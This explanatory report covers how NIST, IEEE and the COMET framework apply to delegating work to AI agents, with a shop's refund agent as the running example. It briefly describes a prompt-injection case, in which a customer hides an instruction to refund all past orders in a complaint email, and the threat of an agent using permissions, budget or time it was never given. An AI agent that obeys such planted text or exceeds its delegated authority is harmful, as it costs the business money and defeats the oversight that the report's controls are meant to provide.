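NIST says it is also revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's overview, lists two additions that supplement the 2023 text without replacing it: a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

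GOVERN 3.2, which covers people's roles in working with AI, belongs to a category whose stated subject is workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could keep the provision and move it elsewhere, but its number or wording may well change. A company that cites GOVERN 3.2 in its delegation policy should include the version and date.

### Describing the task: the AI Use Taxonomy and ALFUS

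The risk framework assumes that an organisation can describe what its AI system does. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024; NIST AI 200-1) provides a vocabulary for this. It defines 16 activities by what the AI system contributes to a person's goal, regardless of technique or industry, so "image analysis" covers both an X-ray and a photo of a kettle. The activities are content creation, content synthesis, decision making, detection, digital assistance, discovery, image analysis, information retrieval, monitoring, performance improvement, personalization, prediction, process automation, recommendation, robotic automation and vehicular automation.

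A task usually combines several of these. If the agent handles the kettle refund by itself, the classification might be:

| Part of the task | Activity |
|---|---|
| Find the order and the refund policy | Information retrieval |
| Look for transit damage in the photo | Image analysis |
| Choose a refund, a replacement or a refusal | Decision making |
| Send the payment | Process automation |
| Write the reply | Content creation |

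If the agent suggests a refund or a replacement and the clerk chooses, the third row changes to "recommendation", which Theofanos and colleagues define as suggesting a manageable set of options, and the other rows stay the same. The taxonomy therefore shows when a decision passes from a person to the AI, which was the change that mattered most in the experiments on failing automation. But it doesn't show whether there is a gate, so an agent that waits until 5 pm for the clerk's veto and one that never tells the clerk anything both count as "decision making".

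The taxonomy is more useful for testing. Theofanos and colleagues expect each activity to need its own measures of performance, and warn that combining them into one score is hard. If the agent finds the right order 99% of the time and judges the photo correctly 80% of the time, its average is almost 90%. But a correct refund needs both, so if the errors are independent, the agent gets only about 79% of refunds right. The 80% is more useful to the shop than the average, because it shows which part of the task to give back to the clerk.

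Theofanos and colleagues started from common uses of AI in industry, then checked their list against catalogues of AI projects at NIST and across the federal government. They still want others to validate it in more fields. According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, the team continues to work with government bodies on it, and organisations can use it to analyse a single task or to sort all their uses of AI. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 made NIST's term for AI in new documents.)

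An older NIST project tried to measure autonomy itself. Its working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS, began in 2003 and brought together government agencies and companies that worked on robotic vehicles. The group rated a vehicle on three axes:

- **mission complexity:** how difficult the job is;
- **environmental complexity:** how difficult the surroundings are;
- **human independence:** how little help the vehicle needs from people.

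A cart that follows a painted line through an empty warehouse needs no help, but it scores low on the first two axes. A robot that searches a collapsed building and occasionally needs directions from its operator is less independent, but its mission and surroundings are far harder. A scale that measured only independence would rank the cart as more advanced.

ALFUS therefore treated autonomy as something a machine achieves in a particular context, whereas Feng and colleagues describe it as a design choice. A high ALFUS rating would suggest that a refund agent can handle vague complaints and bad photos without help, but it would not settle whether the shop should let the agent pay customers without asking. ALFUS is part of the history of robot evaluation and a poor source for rules about who may approve a payment.

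### Agent identity: whom the agent acts for

Once a shop has decided what its AI agent may do, its computer systems have to enforce that decision. In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call sharing credentials "a bad idea in all contexts". Credentials are what a user or program presents to gain access, such as a password or a digital key. Giving a refund agent the clerk's password is the quickest way to start it, but the payment system then cannot tell the agent from the clerk, and the log records the agent's refunds as the clerk's.

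NIST had taken up the problem in February with Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. This is a concept paper, a draft that proposes a project and asks the public for comments. The project would show how existing identity standards can apply to AI agents. Its areas of interest translate fairly directly to the shop:

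- **Identification:** the payment system can tell the agent from the clerk.
- **Authorization:** the agent can pay refunds but cannot, say, change salaries.
- **Access delegation:** the system links the agent to the particular person it acts for.
- **Logging:** each refund in the log carries the agent's own identity.
- **Data flows:** the system tracks where each prompt and input came from.

The last of these matters because the agent reads emails from strangers. A customer could hide an instruction in a complaint, such as "refund all my previous orders too", and the agent might follow it. Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent this attack, called prompt injection, and how to limit the damage afterwards. If the system can tell that the instruction came from a customer's email, it has grounds to refuse it even if the agent accepted it.

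Booth and colleagues list OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE among the existing standards that the project might use. OAuth 2.0 gives a program limited access to a service through a token, a small piece of data that the program presents instead of a password. SPIFFE gives a running program its own cryptographic identity.

However, the concept paper's discussion of delegation consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie the agent's identity to that of a person who approves its actions. They also ask how to apply least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights it needs, to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. For example, the refund agent may find halfway through a case that it needs the courier's tracking records. It can't continue without access to them, but giving it access to everything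 in advance would violate least privilege.

The project also starts with agents inside a company and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later. It covers the shop's own refund agent but not a personal agent that a customer uses to argue for a refund, although shops may soon receive many complaints through such agents.

NIST warns that asking a person to approve each action leads to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login requests until the person accepts one. Feng and colleagues also worried about users who approve everything, but NIST adds a concern about evidence. Companies keep records of approvals partly for non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny having authorised an action. If the clerk approved 400 requests without reading them, the log proves little more than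 that the clerk clicked. One remedy under development is to have the person approve a plan for the whole job in advance, so that the agent asks again only before departing from the plan.

### A delegation credential that expires

A delegation credential records the limits on an agent's authority in a form that other computers can check. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose one that ties an agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time. It is part of a larger identity system for agents. The system uses verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that one party issues, a second holds and a third checks.

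For the refund agent, the shop would issue the credential, the agent would hold it, and the payment system would check it. It might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The refund agent, under its own identifier |
| Acts for | The support manager |
| May do | Read complaints and orders; pay refunds up to €100 |
| Budget | €1,000 a day |
| Valid | Today, 9 am to 5 pm |
| May pass on | The right to read, but not the right to pay |
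| Who can revoke it | The support manager or the finance manager |

Suppose the agent asks to pay €60 for the kettle at 4 pm. The payment system checks that the shop signed the credential and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. It then looks in a register of revoked credentials, compares the time and the amount with the limits, and adds up what the agent has already spent that day. If every check passes, it pays and records both the agent and the support manager. The same request at 5:05 pm fails. If the manager notices something odd at noon and revokes the credential, the agent's next request also fails, regardless of its reasoning.

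These checks correspond to a threat that Ramil and colleagues describe, in which an agent uses a permission it never received, exceeds its budget or continues after its time has run out. The expiry date also limits the damage if a token is stolen. Anyone who finds a copy of an ordinary long-lived token can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

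Ramil and colleagues also want the identity system to recognise the model behind the agent and how it normally behaves. They worry that a dishonest operator could secretly swap in another model. The shop could face a similar problem after a routine update. If its supplier updates the model overnight, a credential that names only "the refund agent" remains valid, although the clerks tested the earlier version.

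Their full design is probably more than a shop needs. They assume an open network with no trusted intermediary, so they favour decentralised identifiers, usually with the register kept on a blockchain. A shop that controls both the agent and the payment system can trust its own server and issue short-lived OAuth tokens with much the same limits.

Checking the agent's credential doesn't establish whether the kettle was cracked. In the example, a €60 refund to a customer who lied passes every check because the agent was authorised to issue it. The credential limits how much the shop can lose when the agent misjudges a claim, but the agent's judgement needs separate testing.

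Sub-delegation is harder, as when the refund agent sends the photo to a second agent that specialises in damage. If the refund agent passes on its own credential, the photo agent can now pay refunds. If it passes on no credential, the photo agent may use a general account instead, and the log no longer shows the link to the support manager. It is better to give the photo agent a narrower credential that lets it read one photo for ten minutes, names the manager, and stops working if the manager revokes the original.

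Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues touch on the problem when they ask about acting "on behalf of" someone, but they do not treat chains of agents separately. In the August post, NIST goes further and points to Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks as they pass it on.

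Even that may not be enough. A reader who commented on the NIST post observed that the work can drift from what the person originally wanted even when every identity in the chain is known and every authorisation is valid. For example, the refund agent asks the photo agent for an assessment, the photo agent asks a pricing agent what a repair would cost, and the customer is offered €11 for a new handle. Each agent stays within its rights, but the shop's policy is to refund cracked kettles in full.

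### What NIST has published since February 2026

The concept paper contributes to a wider programme, which NIST launched on February 17, 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme has three aims: industry-led standards for agents, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead", asked for public comments on agent security, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

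By early December the identity project had produced blog posts but no finished guide. The August post drew on comments on the concept paper, and the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27. The final product is supposed to be a practice guide with example systems that NIST's engineers have built in the laboratory from commercial technology. Such a guide would be far more useful to a shop than a list of questions, though it would still cover access rather than which refunds to delegate.

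NIST has moved faster on related work. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take.

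It is still an open question who is responsible for such incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. For the refund agent, those would be the AI company, the shop and the clerk. NIST does not yet claim to have settled how responsibility is divided among them, so a delegation framework cannot take the answer from NIST.

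### What "grounded in NIST" can mean

A framework can draw on these documents, for instance by rating risks with the SP 800-30 table or by requiring a tested oversight process because of MAP 3.5. But none of the documents recommends the framework's steps or the point at which a task passes to an AI system. Calling the framework "grounded in NIST" wrongly suggests that NIST recommends them.

NIST says the actions in the AI Risk Management Framework "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a set order. Once an organisation has its governance in place, it may carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most users to begin with "map". SP 800-30 sets out a four-part sequence for assessing risk, but someone could complete all four parts and still decide to delegate nothing.

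Other NIST documents also have stages, which adds to the confusion. The October practices divide incident management into five stages, from preparing to reporting. In 2026, NIST also published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for designing tests of AI systems. A shop could use this method to test its refund agent, but the method has no step for deciding who approves the refunds.

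The AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to setting a threshold. After the "map" function, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy a system. This applies to the system as a whole, so it could help the shop decide whether to buy a refund agent, but not whether the agent should handle the €60 kettle refund alone. MEASURE 2.6 adds that the remaining risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which each organisation sets for itself under MAP 1.5. Two shops with the same agent and error rate could therefore both follow NIST's guidance and reach opposite decisions.

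This is a reasonable position for an agency whose guidance has to serve hospitals, banks and shops. A regulator with a narrower field can be more specific. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The framework includes a section on human-in-the-loop controls and risk tiers for agents, though the tiers are only illustrative.

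A shop might therefore accurately state in its policy that it rated its risks with the sample table in SP 800-30 and tested its approval gate under MAP 3.5 of the 2023 framework. If the policy also requires a clerk to approve every refund above €100, the shop should be ready to justify that threshold itself, because NIST did not set it.

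## What IEEE standards contribute

Some delegation frameworks, including COMET, refer to IEEE standards as well as to NIST. Four IEEE documents are relevant to a task like the kettle refund. IEEE 7000 covers the values a system should serve, IEEE 7001 its transparency, IEEE 7009 what it does when it fails, and IEEE 2863 how an organisation's leaders govern AI.

IEEE standards use "shall" for mandatory requirements, whereas IEEE recommended practices mostly use "should". The first three documents are standards and IEEE 2863 is a recommended practice, which affects what a company can claim about each.

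### IEEE 7000: from people's values to system requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 gives organisations five processes for building ethical values into a system as they design it. arc42's *IEEE 7000-2021*, a summary of the standard, lists fairness, privacy and human dignity among these values.

An organisation begins with a concept of operations, which describes how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect. Besides customers and clerks, the shop would list the courier, who pays for some breakages, and the outside supplier that controls the model behind the agent. It would also list customers who can't take a clear photo, perhaps because of poor eyesight.

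The organisation next elicits values by asking the people affected what benefits and harms they expect, working out which values lie behind their answers, and ranking those values. Participants consider the system's consequences, its effect on people's character and the duties it might breach. Customers might want their money quickly but feel that a refusal from a machine amounts to being called a liar. Suppose the shop ranks a fair hearing above speed.

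The organisation then turns each value into requirements. "A fair hearing" is too vague to build or test, so the shop requires a clerk to read the complaint and look at the photo before any refusal goes out. In the fourth process, ethical risk-based design, the organisation looks for ways each requirement could fail. Clerks in a hurry might confirm the agent's refusals without reading them, so the screen could hide the agent's recommendation until the clerk has made a provisional choice. In the last process, transparency management, the organisation keeps the people affected informed of how it has dealt with their values. The shop might tell customers that a person reviews every refusal.

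IEEE (2021) emphasises traceability, the ability to follow a value from the early discussions to a feature of the finished system. If a new manager wants to drop the clerk's review because it delays refusals by a day, the record shows what the review is for.

For delegation, IEEE 7000 mainly informs the choice of task and the autonomy level. It led the shop to put a gate on refusals, and the shop may let small refunds through. A calculation of losses would probably have missed this gate, since a refusal costs nothing that day. A shop that considered only money would put its gate on large payments and let the agent refuse claims freely.

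But another shop could follow the same processes, rank speed first and let the agent refuse claims alone. The international edition of the standard also states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), so the shop can't learn from it how to stop the agent from distrusting blurry photos. IEEE 7000 concentrates on concept and development, so it offers less help with supervising an agent that is already running.

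### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

A clerk who reviews a refusal needs to know why the agent recommended it. IEEE 7001-2021 defines "measurable, testable" levels of transparency (IEEE, 2021). It covers non-physical systems as well as vehicles and care robots (IEEE, 2022), so it can apply to a refund agent.

IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that each group of stakeholders has its own five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The groups include users, people who certify the system, and incident investigators. An agent could therefore reach level 4 for users and only level 1 for investigators. In simplified form, the levels for users are:

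| Level | What the user gets | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system generally works, with examples | A page for clerks on how the agent handles transit damage |
| 2 | Interactive training | Practice with invented complaints |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest action, on request | The clerk asks why the agent paid for the kettle |
| 4 | An explanation of what the system would do in a given situation, on request | The clerk asks what it would do if the customer had used the kettle once |
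| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user | A running commentary, with more detail for a trainee |

These levels are separate from autonomy levels. An agent that pays every claim without asking anyone could still meet level 3, as long as it answers promptly when a clerk asks why it paid the kettle claim. A sufficient answer might be that the photo shows a crack along the spout, the parcel arrived yesterday and the policy covers transit damage.

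A language model can write a fluent reason that had little to do with its decision, so the shop should check some explanations, for example by resubmitting a complaint without the photo. If the agent still cites the crack in the photo, its explanations are not much use to the clerk.

Investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to a failure. Suppose the shop's refund agent pays 300 false claims over a weekend. An investigator would want the emails and photos as the agent received them, the versions of the model and the refund policy, the tools the agent used, and the name of whoever changed its settings on Friday. The short explanations that clerks saw would be a small part of this, and the shop can't reconstruct the rest afterward if nothing recorded it.

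Customers are harder to classify. A customer who chats with the agent is arguably a user, but one whose email a clerk forwards to the agent is closer to a bystander, and the standard has separate levels for the general public and bystanders.

IEEE 7001 is relevant to supervision and recording. A company can use it to assess an existing agent or to specify what a new one must provide. The company still has to decide which level of transparency a refund agent needs, and whether the agent should have the task at all.

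### IEEE 7009: failing safely and returning control

IEEE (2024) describes IEEE 7009-2024 as a technical baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A system fails safely when it moves into a state that keeps damage as low as possible.

The right state depends on the system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which can simply switch off, with a moving driverless vehicle, which might need to slow down gradually and send warning signals. Switching off a refund agent prevents further wrong payments but may leave one payment half finished and dozens of customers without a reply. It would be safer for the agent to stop sending money, record any payment in progress, keep accepting complaints and tell customers that a person will answer.

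Handing control to a person does not by itself make a system safe, because the person may be asleep. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) covers the equivalent problem for robots, which have to remain in a safe state and alert the operator if the transfer of control fails. For refunds, this means the agent stops paying before it calls the clerk and does not start again because nobody answered. A level 6 agent on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which pays at 5 pm unless the clerk objects, would need an exception for failures, because the clerk's silence is weak evidence of consent on an ordinary day and no evidence if the alert went to an empty office.

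The taxonomy also calls for data that lets the operator confirm or rule out explanations before choosing a safe course of action. A clerk told that the agent has stopped with 214 cases pending also needs to know what triggered the stop, which payments have already gone out and which customers have waited longest. For the reasons Bainbridge gave, even this information may not help much if the clerk has not judged a claim for a year.

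The shop also needs a way to detect the failure, because an agent that misreads the refund policy will probably carry on as confidently as before. The shop could use a separate, much simpler program that stops payments when an hour's refunds reach three times the usual total.

IEEE 7009 is therefore most relevant to stopping an agent. The shop still has to decide how large a loss it will tolerate and which clerk to contact. The original plan for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017) included certifying systems on a scale from weak to strong. The published scope does not mention this scale, so a supplier that advertises a "strong" rating under IEEE 7009 should explain where the rating comes from.

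IEEE has been developing an extension, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, since November 2024. It will cover interventions when a system in operation behaves abnormally. This is closer to the shop's daily problem than the design of the agent, which its supplier has mostly settled.

### IEEE 2863: governance by an organisation's leaders

IEEE 2863-2026 is a recommended practice for an organisation's governing body, such as a company's board. The project began in February 2020, and IEEE approved the document on June 4, 2026. According to the summary in IEEE (2026), it contains principles for the governing body to consider and prioritise, processes for implementing them, and case studies that include conflicts between principles. IEEE (2026) lists human oversight, accountability, controllability, auditing and incident response among the subjects of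 the 77-page approved draft.

The shop's refund log creates a conflict of this sort. Investigators would like the shop to keep everything, but the log contains customers' addresses and photos of their kitchens. The board might keep full records for 90 days and only the amounts and decisions after that. It might also require a quarterly audit and a named person accountable for any agent that can move money.

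IEEE 2863 thus guides supervision and record-keeping from the top of the organisation. Managers must still work out whether an agent should handle cracked kettles and at what autonomy level. The wording is also soft, since a board that should "consider" a process can do so, reject it for good reasons and still have followed the recommendation.

Older references to IEEE 2863 need care because IEEE described the project's scope somewhat differently before the document was approved. The earlier description listed criteria such as safety and minimising bias, and process steps for auditing, training and compliance. A framework that cited IEEE 2863 in 2025 was citing an unfinished draft.

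### Projects on AI agents

A "P" before an IEEE number means the document is still a project. IEEE has authorised a group to write it, but the text may change or never be published. For example, IEEE withdrew a project on AI chips for computer vision in 2026 (IEEE, 2026).

Five of IEEE's approval lists from November 2025 to September 2026 name about a dozen new projects on agents and no finished standard for them. The subjects vary a good deal. IEEE (2025) authorised one on agents that manage knowledge, and IEEE (2026) authorised several on industrial agents and one on using agents to manage food waste in schools. The projects most relevant to the shop are:

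| Project | Authorised | Subject | Possible use for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3709 | September 2025 | A technical framework for agentic AI | Too broadly described to tell |
| P3953 | February 2026 | Safe and explainable use of conversational AI | The agent's chats with customers |
| P3931 | March 2026 | How agents describe themselves and find one another | Finding a specialist agent to assess a photo |
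| P7022 | March 2026 | Trustworthy generative and agentic AI in companies | Checking, escalating and recording refund decisions |

P7022, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to a standard for the refund agent, and its scope explicitly includes customer service. It is to set requirements for human verification, for escalation when the system has low confidence, and for tracing an action back to the prompt that led to it. It would also measure how often a system makes unsupported claims, such as the agent telling a customer that the policy excludes used kettles when the policy contains no such rule.

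Under such a standard, the agent might pass an unclear photo to a clerk, and the log would show when it did so and how long the clerk took. This would inform supervision and recording, and perhaps the autonomy level, since low confidence would become a reason for a gate. However, the project excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning, so the standard would apply to the agent's claim about the policy but not to how the agent decides to check the order, skip the courier's records and pay.

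P3931 has a similar gap for sub-delegation because its scope excludes identity frameworks, trust scoring and collaborative governance policies. The standard could help the refund agent find a photo agent, but the shop would need another way to decide whether to trust the photo agent and who is responsible for its mistakes.

P8000.1, a project on scoring trustworthiness, is further along. The IEEE working group approved a first draft in April 2026. IEEE lists accountability, and human agency and oversight, among the properties it would score. A score could help the shop compare two suppliers' agents, though much of the oversight depends on the shop's own clerks.

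### Conformity and inspiration

An organisation conforms to a standard if it meets every mandatory requirement that applies to it and can show evidence. Taking an idea from a standard without conforming to it is also legitimate, but describing this as "informed by IEEE standards" can sound like a claim of conformance.

A delegation framework cannot conform to IEEE 7001 or IEEE 7009, because those standards apply to autonomous systems and a framework is a method for people to follow. It can borrow from the standards or require agents to conform to them. IEEE 7000 covers processes, so an organisation could conform to it while designing a particular agent, but that conformity would not extend to every agent the organisation later chose with the same framework.

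"Informed by" should mean that the framework would have been different without the standard. For example, its authors might require every agent to explain its latest action on request because of level 3 for users in IEEE 7001. What a reader needs in order to check a claim depends on how strong it is:

| Claim | What it should mean | What to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Informed by the standard | A particular rule came from it | The standard's number and year, the provision, and the rule it led to |
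| Applies part of the standard | The organisation followed that part as written | Also the parts it left out |
| Conforms to the standard | The organisation or system meets every applicable requirement | Also the system and version, the evidence, and who assessed it |

In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the working group, introduces a public list of 505 sources for IEEE 7009 and its planned extension, and warns that a source's presence on the list does not imply that it influenced the standard. Similarly, a framework that lists IEEE 7009 among its references may not have been influenced by it. If a framework names the provision it used, readers can check it fairly easily because IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 are free to read.

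A good conformity claim is specific. For example, a shop might state that version 3.2 of its refund agent meets level 3 for users under IEEE 7001-2021, and that the support manager tested this on 50 claims. "IEEE compliant" leaves out the standard, the stakeholder group, the level and the assessor. The shop also can't simply repeat its supplier's claim, because it may have removed a feature that the supplier built and tested, such as an explanation button.

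## COMET: a seven-step model that produces a RACI chart

COMET is a framework for deciding which tasks go to people and which go to AI agents. In *Building COMET* (Arkona Research, April 6, 2026), its developer describes it as grounded in NIST's SP 800-30 and informed by IEEE standards. The article includes a decision rule in a few lines of code, so readers can enter numbers and see who gets the task.

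Arkona Research is a small company that develops agent systems. Its founder, Jhon Arango, is a security engineer with more than 20 years in the US Air Force, the National Security Agency and the defence industry. The company uses COMET to govern its own agents and offers consulting workshops based on it.

All the public descriptions of COMET come from Arkona's website, and nobody outside the company seems to have published an evaluation. The home page, Arkona Research's *Agentic AI System of Systems* (2026), says that an automated agent publishes new posts daily. Arkona Research's *The 5-Agent Editorial Pipeline* says that five AI agents research, write, check, edit and publish the articles. A person steps in only if an article crosses a set threshold, for example if the checking agent disputes or cannot verify more than 30% of its claims.

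This may be why the articles contradict one another. Arkona Research (2026) dated 15 of them April 5 and another six April 6. Four of the April 5 articles each give a different port number (a program's address on a computer) for the program that passes messages between agents. In its account of the seven steps, Arkona Research leaves the final decision on misleading claims to a human editor, but it also gives that editor a port number. The articles offer useful ideas about delegation, but they are weak evidence of how Arkona's system runs.

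### Three descriptions under one name

Arkona uses the name COMET for a process, a seven-level scale and a five-level scale:

| Where | What the name stands for | What COMET consists of | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of April 6 | Collaborative Ownership, Mitigation, Evaluation, and Transparency | Seven steps, from dividing up the work to keeping an audit trail | A person, the AI, or the AI with a person's review |
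| Article of April 5 | Not explained | Seven levels, from "Define" to "Autonomy" | A level for each task |
| Home page | Cognitive Operations & Mission Effectiveness Taxonomy | Five levels, from fully human to fully autonomous | A RACI chart |

Arkona Research also has a project page with another seven-step workflow, which ends by generating code. "Step 5" could mean the decision step of the process, or the level on the seven-level scale at which the agent acts alone. "Stage four" confused the shop's manager in the same way.

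The seven levels come from Arkona Research's *Building an AI Governance Taxonomy*. In simplified form, with refunds alongside, they are:

| Level | What happens | The refund task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | A person sets the goal, limits and criteria for success | The manager writes the refund policy |
| 2. Monitor | The AI does the task while a person watches | The agent pays while the clerk follows along |
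| 3. Review | A person checks the AI's output before any action | The clerk checks the agent's decision before money goes out |
| 4. Approve | The AI proposes an action and a person approves it | The clerk clicks "approve" |
| 5. Delegate | The AI acts alone, with a fallback | The agent pays, and passes the case on if it can't find the order |
| 6. Supervise | The AI does a series of tasks and a person handles exceptions | The agent settles the day's claims and the manager sees the strange ones |
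| 7. Autonomy | The AI works independently, learning and adapting | The agent pays and changes its own methods over time |

The order of the levels is odd because level 3 gives the clerk more control than level 2. At level 2 the money may leave before the clerk can object, while at level 3 the clerk sees the decision first. Levels 3 and 4 are almost the same for a refund. Level 1 describes work that the manager has to do before delegating at any level.

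The meaning of level 5 also varies. In the article on levels, an agent at level 5 monitors network connections and needs no human intervention in normal operation. In the article on the editorial pipeline, publishing is at step 5, and people have a limited time to stop an article before it goes out. That resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes the action.

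On the home page's five-level scale, levels 1 and 2 are both labelled "human", level 3 is "hybrid", level 4 is "AI-led" and level 5 is "AI". Four of the 12 sample tasks, including invoice processing, are at level 5, although the top level of the seven-level scale is only for the most mature agents and well-defined tasks. Expense reporting is at level 4. A refund resembles both invoice processing and expense reporting, but the shop couldn't tell from either label whether a clerk sees the kettle claim before the agent pays.

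### The seven steps applied to refunds

The process is the most useful of the three descriptions, because a shop could follow it:

1. **Decomposition.** Divide the work into tasks and draw a diagram of which tasks depend on which.
2. **Risk.** Rate how likely each task is to fail and how much harm a failure would do, then give it a risk score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical).
3. **AI capability.** Give the AI a confidence score from 0 to 1, based on its accuracy, its handling of unusual cases and how well people can follow its reasoning.
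4. **Human skills.** Where the AI is not good enough, work out what skills a person would need.
5. **Decision.** Combine the risk and confidence scores to choose who does the task.
6. **Monitoring.** Track errors, completion times and how often people override the AI, and update the confidence score.
7. **Audit trail.** Log every action, whoever performed it.

For refunds, the shop would separate the work into finding the order, judging the damage, choosing a remedy, paying and replying. The diagram would show that every other task depends on finding the right order. The shop might still give that task a risk score of 1 because the search itself does no harm. But if the agent finds the wrong order, the clerk who later reviews the refund will compare the photo with another customer's order. The decision rule doesn't account for such dependencies, so the shop has to raise the first task's risk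 score by hand.

The rule also doesn't use the fourth step. It has no input for human skill, so it can assign a task to a person even if no one the shop employs can do it.

### Working the decision rule

The published code tests the following conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the risk is 4 or 5 and the confidence is below 0.8, a person does the task.
2. If the risk is 5, a person does the task.
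3. If the confidence is at least 0.9, the AI does it alone.
4. In all other cases, the AI does it and a person reviews the result.

Here is what the rule gives for some tasks in the shop, with invented scores:

| Task | Risk | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund every buyer of a recalled kettle | 5 | 0.99 | Person |
| Decide refunds above €100, with the first version of the agent | 4 | 0.70 | Person |
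| The same, with a better version | 4 | 0.85 | AI, then review |
| The same, with the best version | 4 | 0.95 | AI alone |
| Sort complaints by product | 1 | 0.95 | AI alone |
| Guess from an angry email which product it is about | 1 | 0.30 | AI, then review |

The first row is reassuring because critical tasks stay with people whatever the confidence score. But risks of 1, 2 and 3 always give the same result, so a shop doesn't need to debate whether a task is a 2 or a 3. Once confidence reaches 0.9, a risk of 4 gets the same treatment too. If a score of 0.95 meant that the agent was right 95% of the time, the agent would make about one mistake in every 20 large refunds, with no clerk to catch it.

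For tasks with a risk of 4, small differences in confidence also change who does the work. A person does all of it at 0.79, while the agent works without review at 0.90. Suppose the shop bases the score on accuracy alone, and the agent gets 45 of 50 old claims right in a test. It scores 0.90 and works alone, but with so few claims, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, which covers all three possible results. The shop would need a much larger test or a higher threshold for removing the reviewer.

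The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. An agent with a confidence of 0.3 still gets the task if the risk is low, and so would one with a confidence of 0. The shop's agent can't phone the courier, for example, yet under the rule it would get that task and a clerk would review the result. This conflicts with the fourth step, which is to look for a person where the AI is not good enough.

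A poor agent can still be worth using if its mistakes are easy to spot. If it suggests an order number from a long email thread, the clerk can check the number in seconds. Checking its judgment of a crack takes nearly as long as judging the crack, so the clerk might as well do that without the agent. COMET's rule has no input for verifiability or reversibility, both of which Tomašev and colleagues want a delegator to weigh. The code also doesn't specify whether the review comes before or after the action takes effect, which matters much more for a payment than for a draft reply.

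Arkona Research calls the code a simplified example, so the working version may handle some of these cases. Anyone who copies the published version should at least add a minimum confidence score for using the agent and require a review before any irreversible action.

### Where the two scores come from

The rule depends entirely on two scores, and Arkona gives no complete method for calculating either.

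The seven-step article bases its risk score on likelihood and impact, as SP 800-30 does. Arkona Research's *Why Every AI System Needs a Risk Engine* instead multiplies threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5. In SP 800-30, threats and vulnerabilities already help determine likelihood, so this formula counts them twice.

The article's example doesn't follow the formula either. Its four scores are 3, 2, 4 and 4, which multiply to 96, but the published risk score is 16. The most likely explanation is that the program multiplied only likelihood and impact, which would fit Arango's description of the risk engine as "5×5".

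The difference matters because the decision rule uses a score from 1 to 5, and Arkona doesn't explain how to convert to that scale. If the shop divides each possible range into five equal bands, 96 out of 625 is in the lowest band and 16 out of 25 is in the fourth. With a confidence of 0.7, the first version assigns the task to the AI with a review, and the second assigns it to a person.

COMET also inherits a weakness of NIST's sample table. The shop gave a low risk rating to an attack that could refund a whole month of orders, because the attack was unlikely. "Low" would be about 2 on COMET's scale, so an agent with a confidence of 0.9 could issue those refunds on its own.

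The confidence score combines accuracy, robustness (how well the AI handles unusual or messy cases) and explainability, but Arkona publishes no formula. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on these. For a task with a risk of 4, the choice of formula decides the result:

| Way of combining the scores | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy counts for 80% and the others for 10% each | 0.91 | AI alone |
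| Plain average | 0.82 | AI, then review |
| Lowest of the three | 0.60 | Person |

A manager who wants to automate refunds could therefore choose the formula that permits it, so the shop should choose the formula before it tests the agent. The shop also has to define a correct result, which Arkona Research found harder than it expected, even for its own system health reports.

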